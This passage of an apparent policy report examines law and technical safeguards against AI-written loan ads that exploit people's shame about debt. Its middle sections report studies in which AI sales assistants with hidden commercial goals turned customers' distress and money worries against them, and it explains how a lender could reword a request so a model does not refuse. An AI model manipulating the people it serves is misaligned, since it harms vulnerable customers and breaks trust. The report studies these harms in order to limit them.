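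This part of the ruling doesn't fit message B well. Warby's main worry was a vulnerability that a company can't see, but the lender picked people because its targeting flagged them as ashamed. Its records would show what it believed about them, so nobody would need to inquire into its state of mind. The court's answer is that consent has to mean the same thing for every business, and that other parts of the law can protect vulnerable people.

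Companies also have a duty to process personal data fairly. Warby suggested that processing might be unfair if the company knew or should have known that something had overridden the person's will or compromised their ability to choose. Sky Betting's barrister had accepted at the trial that a gambling company couldn't rely on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis other than consent, to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler.

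In Britain, someone affected by the vulnerability that a company uses can still give valid consent. If a borrower agrees at two in the morning to be profiled, and the form is clear and honest, the consent is valid, and a regulator would have to argue that the lender's use of it was unfair. The lender's targeting list would be good evidence of what it knew. It would be harder to show that shame about a debt compromises someone's ability to choose in the way that an addiction can.

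RTM's case isn't over. Lopez (2026), a partner at the firm that represented Sky Betting, says in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* that the court went on to find RTM's consent to direct marketing valid and sent the remaining issues to a different High Court judge. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) says those issues include fairness and whether data about RTM's gambling was special category data. If it was, an ordinary tick in a marketing box may not have been enough.

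Gamblers who sue for negligence have done no better. In December 2025, in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the Court of Appeal dismissed a claim that depended mainly on whether Betfair knew or ought to have known that a customer was a problem gambler. In November 2026, the High Court dismissed a claim over the suicide of Luke Ashton, another Betfair customer, and refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care, according to *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026). *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports a lawyer's view that the ruling narrows when an operator can be held to have known of a customer's disorder. If judges read "should have known" as narrowly in data protection cases, the fairness argument will help few people.

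### British consumer law

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has governed unfair marketing since 6 April 2025. Like the EU's directive on unfair practices, it bans misleading or aggressive marketing and failures of professional diligence that are likely to change the average consumer's decision. It also bans a list of practices outright.

The Act defines vulnerability more broadly than the European directive. It lists age, health, credulity and a person's circumstances as possible causes, and the circumstances don't have to be especially serious, so a recent bereavement or unpaid bills could qualify. The test for vulnerable groups is otherwise much the same as the directive's.

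Calling message B aggressive would be harder. The usual argument would be undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure. A regulator could argue that the lender's secret knowledge of people's shame gave it power over them. The lender would reply that it had never dealt with these people and that they could scroll past. The regulator would probably do better to challenge the missing interest rate, because a reader deciding whether to click would want to know it.

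The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide such cases without going to court, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It opened its first eight investigations under these powers in November 2025. They covered matters such as hidden fees and misleading time-limited offers, and none required it to prove what a customer was feeling.

When the marketer is a lender, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty may be more useful than either law. Since July 2023, it has required financial firms to act in good faith towards retail customers, and the regulator's examples of bad faith include exploiting people's emotions to create demand for a product. The lender instructed the LLM to appeal to embarrassment, and message B doesn't mention any feature of the loan. Both facts would weaken an argument that the lender's customers already wanted to be rid of their debts.

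### The Federal Trade Commission's two tests

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. When a company aims a message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

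The FTC could argue that "Clear what you owe" is deceptive, because borrowers would still owe the money, only to a different lender. Someone desperate to be free of a debt may be especially likely to miss this. "Nobody has to know" would be misleading if the lender reported its loans to credit agencies. If the lender removed both phrases but kept the appeal to shame, the FTC would lose most of its case for deception.

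The FTC would then have to show that the practice was unfair, which has three parts:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

A small loss can count as substantial if many people suffer it, but distress alone ordinarily doesn't. If 10,000 American borrowers each replaced a debt at 25% with the lender's $1,000 loan at 39%, they would lose about $64 each, or $640,000 in total. The lender's best defence would be the second part of the test, since borrowers see the rate before they sign and can walk away. The FTC would have a stronger case if the lender revealed the rate only after an hour of forms, or if its chatbot kept pressing people who tried to leave.

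In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC gave selling fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients as an example of undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. This example comes close to exploitation, but it also involves fraud. The FTC has said much less about truthful marketing that appeals to someone's weakness.

Most of the FTC's work on sensitive advertising has concerned how companies handle personal data. In 2023, it ordered the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised people privacy, then passed their email addresses and answers from its mental health questionnaire to companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. It also alleged that BetterHelp had used people's history of therapy to have Facebook find others like them. The order bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp admitted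 no wrongdoing.

The broken promise made that case easier, although the FTC also alleged that using and sharing health information without clear consent was unfair in itself. The lender made no such promise, and information about debt isn't health information.

The agency has since become more cautious about acting against AI tools, though it is still examining chatbots that form relationships with children. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they test for harm to young users. In December 2025, it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews, saying that the order burdened innovation. If the FTC holds to this view, it is more likely to pursue the lender than the company whose model wrote message B.

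Another federal law fits the lender's conduct more closely. It bans "abusive" practices in consumer finance, including taking unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests when choosing a product. The regulator doesn't have to prove substantial injury. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces this law, has cut back sharply since early 2025, so a state attorney general would be more likely to bring a case.

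### State limits on data and chatbots

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, covers information about physical and mental health, including information inferred by software from other data. It would apply, for example, if a shop used software to infer from someone's purchases that they were depressed. A company needs consent to collect such data for advertising and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can sue over violations.

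Utah has gone further for mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, it has barred their suppliers from using what someone types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except when advertising the chatbot itself. This is the nearest American equivalent to a ban on emotionally targeted advertising. The law doesn't cover general-purpose assistants, even when people confide in them.

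Laws on companion chatbots deal mostly with safety. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires these services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026, with similar duties on suicide, extra protection for minors and a right to sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the California bill that would have restricted reward tactics that encourage heavy use. A companion chatbot would not breach either law just by answering an adult's goodbye with "I exist solely for you". Both laws exclude ordinary customer service bots, which may include the lender's.

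In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation that would override many of them, but not child safety rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these statutes stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Washington's law should be at less risk than the chatbot laws because it regulates health data whether or not a company uses AI.

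### Free speech and message B

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects truthful commercial speech. If a state banned ads that target people because software has inferred that they have an emotional vulnerability, courts would apply the test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about an electricity company's advertising. Under that test, a state may ban ads that are misleading or promote something illegal. To ban other ads, it must show that it has a substantial interest and that the ban directly advances that interest and restricts no more speech than is reasonably necessary.

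The state's lawyers would first call message B misleading about clearing debts. They would then argue that the state has a substantial interest in protecting people in distress from ruinous loans, citing *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995). There, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred lawyers for 30 days from writing to accident victims and bereaved families. The rule was narrow and supported by a study. A ban on using inferred distress would still let the lender advertise to everyone else.

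The lender's lawyers would cite *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), about a lawyer who wanted to send letters to people facing foreclosure, urging them to call at once. The US Supreme Court held that the state couldn't ban such letters outright merely because they were aimed at people with a known problem, since a reader can put a letter aside or throw it away. The lawyers would also rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the court struck down a Vermont law that limited the use of pharmacy records to tailor sales pitches to doctors. They would argue that the state could cap interest rates or require lenders to disclose them, without restricting what lenders say to whom.

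The state would struggle most to show that its ban directly advances its interest, because courts want evidence of harm and no published experiment has measured the harm from AI-written appeals to shame. A lift test showing that message B pushed people into arrears would greatly help the state, but without one the lender would probably defeat a broad ban. A narrower law that covers only high-cost loans, or stops companies from using health data without consent, would be more likely to survive. Courts are also more tolerant of rules that require factual disclosures, such as New York's label for AI-generated performers.

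A state can avoid much of this argument by regulating the loan instead of the ad. New York generally treats interest above 25% as criminal usury, so a non-bank lender couldn't offer a 39% loan there, and the First Amendment doesn't protect ads for illegal loans.

### Data, practice or injury

The laws differ in what someone has to prove, which largely determines who could act against message B.

| Law | Burden falls on | What decides the case |
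|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR and PECR | The data | Whether the company can prove valid consent, and whether it used the data fairly |
| British consumer law | The practice | Whether the message would change the decision of an average member of the targeted group |
| FTC: deception | The practice | Whether the message misleads people about something important |
| FTC: unfairness | The injury | Whether people suffered substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid |
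| Washington's health data law | The data | Whether the company used health information, including inferences, without consent |
| Utah's chatbot law | The data and the practice | Whether what a user typed to a mental health chatbot influenced an ad |

Rules about data are the easiest to enforce because a company's records can settle most cases, but they allow a cruel message if the company has valid consent. Rules about the practice address what is wrong with message B more directly, but they are more open to dispute, and in the United States they must also satisfy the First Amendment.

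A legal test based on injury best protects harmless advertising, including the debt charity's letter about shame, but it works only if someone has measured the injury. The lender is best placed to measure it but has little reason to, because a lift test that found 100 extra people in arrears would give the FTC the evidence it needs to bring a case against the lender.

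## Limits built into models, advertising systems and tests

Courts and regulators usually act after people have borrowed money. Technical limits can apply earlier, at five points in a campaign: the data used to choose recipients, the model that writes the message, the test used to pick the winning message, the platform that delivers it and the software on the recipient's device.

### Removing signals of distress

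A platform could delete its most revealing data, such as late-night searches about debt, before targeting begins. The lender then couldn't use those searches to select message B's audience. The main drawback is that the free debt-advice service couldn't use them to find people either.

Deletion fails when the remaining data contains proxies, which are signals that carry much the same information as the deleted one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of users are in financial distress. The platform no longer has their searches, but it knows who is online after midnight (60% of people in distress and 20% of everyone else) and who has just moved to a cheaper phone contract (50% and 10%). If the two signals are independent within each group, then for someone who shows both

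odds of distress = (5 / 95) × (60 / 20) × (50 / 10) ≈ 0.79

which is a probability of 44%. Nobody has to look for such combinations, because a delivery algorithm that predicts clicks on message B will learn them by itself.

Facebook tried this kind of deletion in 2019, after a legal settlement over discrimination in housing, job and credit ads. It had a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and it built a special version that ignored characteristics such as age and gender. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, by Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, found that the special version's audiences were skewed by age and gender almost as much as the ordinary version's. Facebook agreed to withdraw the special version in 2022. The ads someone has already seen can also act as a proxy, because LLMs can build a profile of that person from them. *When Ads Become Profiles*,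 by Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), examines this risk.

A platform that deletes a signal of distress can look for proxies by training a model to predict that signal from the remaining data, although this requires some correctly labelled people. Platforms should limit how they use these signals rather than ban every use, because a platform that deletes them all can't withhold loan ads from people in trouble or check whether those ads harmed them.

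### Keeping research on human weaknesses out of models

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (*Noema* magazine, November 2025), the American law professor Skladany calls on lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from the data used to train AI models. The ban would cover, for example, research on loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Companies would document what they had excluded and hand over random samples of their data, and hackers could earn bounties for extracting banned material from a finished model.

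Filtering training data has shown promise in another field. For the *Deep Ignorance* project, the research lab EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered risky biology out of the data used to train models (Fortune, 2025). The filtered models were harder to teach the material later, but they could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt.

Persuasion would be much harder to filter because examples of it appear well beyond specialist papers. Novels, sales letters and arguments between couples all show how shame works. A model can also learn from results without a theory of why people clicked, as AdLlama did from millions of pairs of ads. Skladany concedes that AI might work out human weaknesses from how people communicate, but argues that this is no reason to do nothing now.

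The ban would also have drawbacks. A model that had never read about loss aversion would be worse at explaining a sales trick to the person facing it, or at helping an auditor write a codebook. Skladany would allow exceptions for medicine, public health and education, but consumer protection would need one too. For advertising, the ban seems likely to remove more useful knowledge than harmful ability.

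### What the model companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its services to manipulate people or "exploit people's vulnerabilities". They also ban real-money gambling and profiling that infers sensitive attributes. A specific ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools, but the lender's instruction to appeal to people embarrassed by debt would probably breach the broader rules.

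OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version, reposted by the Chinese developer site CSDN, ruled out using OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

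The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to persuade people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also bars businesses from directing Claude to manipulate its own users against their interests, for instance through false urgency. These rules concern what Claude says on its own behalf. When someone asks Claude to write persuasive copy for them to send, it is meant to weigh the likely harms and benefits.

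The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI concentrates on deception such as scams and impersonation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks in its most advanced models, but only where the harm could be severe and large in scale. By contrast, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its framework in April 2025.

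None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

### How often models comply

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, with another model playing the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them, while Mistral 7B accepted most. But when Claude accepted a task, it used unethical tactics more than most of the other models. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) found that many models would often try to persuade people on harmful topics, such as radicalisation, that they refused to help with directly.

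Liu and colleagues also set 100 tasks with neutral goals. When they gave Claude information about the target's vulnerabilities, its scores rose from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals and from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping, on a scale from 0 to 2. The same Claude model did the scoring, although people who checked its judgements found 92.6% of them accurate. All eight models are now old, but the finding matters because most advertisers have a neutral goal, such as selling a loan.

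Telling a model not to deceive people only partly prevents manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations with people about public policy. When they told it to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they instead gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% still did.

In a separate financial task, telling the model to manipulate participants made little difference to how likely they were to switch to its preferred investment or stake a bonus on their choice. The instruction did make the model better at strengthening views people already held. A company that banned manipulative tactics might therefore lose fewer sales than it feared.

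### Why an ordinary request passes

The lender could avoid a refusal by deleting the mention of embarrassment and asking for "ten short loan adverts that stress discretion and a fresh start". Many honest businesses might ask for the same thing. The model has no information that the platform will show the adverts to people who search at night for help with debt, or that an earlier test showed who responds to such messages.

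Models are also meant to follow a business's instructions within limits. OpenAI said in March 2026 that models should follow a chain of command that includes instructions from developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. A model that questioned every sales request would annoy the many honest businesses that use it.

A customer's vulnerability may become apparent to a sales chatbot only after the business has written the chatbot's instructions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on everyday decisions with two options. They first recorded which option each model recommended, then told it, without the customer's knowledge, to get the customer to choose the other. The basic instruction never mentioned vulnerability, but 14 models pushed the assigned option and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to promote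 it. In one example, an airline's assistant had always recommended a $420 refund to a customer short of money. Once it had the sales goal, it cited her tight budget as a reason to take a $150 voucher.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model in the test, used the customer's situation as leverage more often when money was tight than when it wasn't. The difference was 21.6 percentage points after adjusting for how it behaved without a goal. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the assigned option in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3%, but exploited people short of money less than people who said money was no problem. It advised one person who was short of money against the paid seat it was supposed to sell.

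Developers can therefore build models that resist such goals. But every goal in the test went against the model's own recommendation, so the results don't show whether GPT-6.1-sol would also refuse to sell something that suited the customer.

### A limit on harm in any subgroup

A guardrail metric catches harm that nobody mentioned in the instructions. The lender would choose a message by this rule:

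maximise sales, subject to harm in every subgroup ≤ the limit

It might measure harm by the default rate among borrowers and set the limit at 15%. Suppose message B brings in 1,000 borrowers and people in distress make up 18% of them, the same as their share of the message's clicks.

| Borrowers won by message B | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 180 | 54 | 30% |
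| Everyone else | 820 | 41 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |

The overall rate is well below the limit, but the rate for people in distress is twice the limit, so the lender must reject B even though it gets more clicks. If A passes the same check, the lender uses A and gives up about 9% of the clicks B would have brought. The limit has to work as a veto because a lender already counts defaults as a cost, and interest from other borrowers can cover that cost.

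Two messages can also have the same default rate but harm different numbers of people. Among 10,000 people in distress, B gets 400 clicks and A gets 100. If one click in ten leads to a loan and 14% of the borrowers default, both messages pass, but five or six of B's borrowers default, compared with one or two of A's. The lender should therefore also limit the number of defaults per 10,000 people who see a message.

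Because clicks arrive at once but defaults take months to appear, an adaptive test could show B to most of the audience long before anyone misses a payment. The lender can watch for earlier signs, such as a missed first payment or a cancelled loan, if these have predicted default in its past records. It can also cap the number of people in distress who see B until it has the results.

That cap makes the numbers small. If 5,000 people in distress see B, about 20 will borrow. Even if the true default rate is 30%, there is about a one-in-nine chance that three or fewer of them default and B appears to meet the limit. The lender could require 95% confidence that the rate is below 15%, but then B would pass only if none of the 20 borrowers defaulted. A message with a true default rate of 5% would fail nearly two times in three. Pooling the results of all versions that make the same appeal would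 give a fairer test.

Pooling also prevents a lender from gaming the metric by writing so many versions that none has enough borrowers to test. The lender could still define distress so narrowly that few people qualify, as Sky Betting did with its financial triggers, or refinance struggling borrowers so that they never formally default. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales should set the definitions before the test and check them against the raw records.

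Instructing a model to behave well does not replace measuring harm. In El and Zou's simulations, training models to increase sales also increased deceptive marketing, even though El and Zou had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

Some checks can run before anyone sees a message. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes a shopping system that chose which appeal to use for each customer, such as urgency or popularity, and raised clicks by 12.5%. The paper warns that an LLM may write "Only 1 left!" when plenty are in stock. Software can check that claim against the stock record, but it can't check an appeal to shame in the same way.

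### Caps and barred categories on platforms

A platform could cap the number of versions of an ad. If the lender's 200,000 recipients saw 20 versions instead of 5,000, a reviewer could read them all, and each would reach enough people to produce useful figures. The cap would burden advertisers with good reasons for variety, such as those who write in many languages. The lender might evade it by opening several accounts. A chatbot that writes new text for each person has no fixed versions to count, so a platform would have to cap or review its instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues suggest making businesses register the commercial goals they give their assistants.

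A minimum audience size is meant to stop advertisers from singling out individuals. In 2021, José González-Cabañas and colleagues showed that this protection can fail. They aimed 21 Facebook campaigns at three members of their own team, using only lists of interests, and nine reached only the intended person. Platforms could prevent this by applying the minimum to the number of people who actually see an ad, but a lender could still target 10,000 people who are all ashamed of their debts.

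A platform could ban personalised ads for loans, gambling and weight loss, and select ads for these products by page and country instead. The ban would have to cover the delivery algorithm as well as the advertiser's targeting. Even then, the lender would probably keep message B, because it also performs better with a general audience, and people in distress would still be the most likely to click on it. A ban on personalisation therefore works best together with a guardrail metric.

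User controls let recipients choose which ads to limit. Google, for example, lets people ask to see fewer ads about gambling, alcohol, dating and weight loss. Such controls can be less effective than users expect. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation tested similar buttons for YouTube's video recommendations with more than 22,000 volunteers. Blocking a channel prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while pressing "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

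A request to block gambling ads may reveal a gambling problem, so platforms should never use it for targeting. The ICO says greater automation should help companies pass people's choices, including withdrawn consent, along the whole advertising supply chain. Topic controls should still allow ads for addiction clinics.

### Software that filters ads for the recipient

An assistant on someone's phone could hide message B or rewrite it as "A lender is offering you a loan and doesn't state the interest rate". It could also do this for emails, which a platform's limits don't cover. But websites would lose advertising income, and people in distress may be the least likely to install one.

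Jiang, Li and colleagues have already trained such a detector. Given both sides of an exchange, it could tell with 83% accuracy whether a chatbot's sales push exploited the customer's situation. As a filter, though, it would work less well for vulnerable customers, who need it most. Among replies from openly available models, it missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative pushes aimed at them, compared with 8% to 16% of those aimed at other customers. The researchers suggest that this is because comforting and manipulative sentences often use the same words.

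A filter's maker may have interests that conflict with those of its users. Adblock Plus, an ad blocker, lets some ads through by default, and its maker charges large companies for this. A company that sells advertising in its AI assistant has a similar conflict. Qiu and Mei note that an AI company can favour its own products even if no advertiser pays it, and that sellers can win business from shopping agents by rewriting product descriptions. A filter that reads someone's messages also collects information about which appeals affect them. It should run on the person's own device where possible, and its maker should earn nothing from the ads it lets through.

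### Lost personalisation and less careful firms

Limits could take away personalisation that people value. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than others. To reduce the risk of manipulation, she proposes "bounded personalisation", in which a model adapts to each person but the same safety rules apply to everyone. The lender could still adjust the language, the size of the loan and the repayment date. Advertisers may not lose much either, because tailoring added little in the more realistic tests.

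The debt-advice service has more to lose, because shame may be the only appeal that works for it. It could ask for an exemption, as some of OpenAI's partners can ask for exemptions from the company's usage rules, and a regulator could require evidence that the service helps people. Applying would take time and money that a small charity may not have.

If a model refuses a lender's request, the lender can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a supplier monitoring its use. The nine open models in Jiang, Li and colleagues' test pushed the assigned option in 54.1% of replies to the basic instruction, so the lender could easily find one that complied. Limits inside models mostly restrain companies that use whatever tool is convenient, but they are still worth having because many small advertisers rely on the writing tools that platforms give them.

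Limits on delivery and testing are harder to avoid than limits built into a model because they apply whichever model wrote message B. The lender could move to a less careful platform, but it would reach fewer people there, and a regulator could still demand its loan default figures. If the lender emailed message B from its own servers, no platform could block it, and the remaining safeguards would be the law, the lender's own guardrail metric and any filter the recipient had installed.
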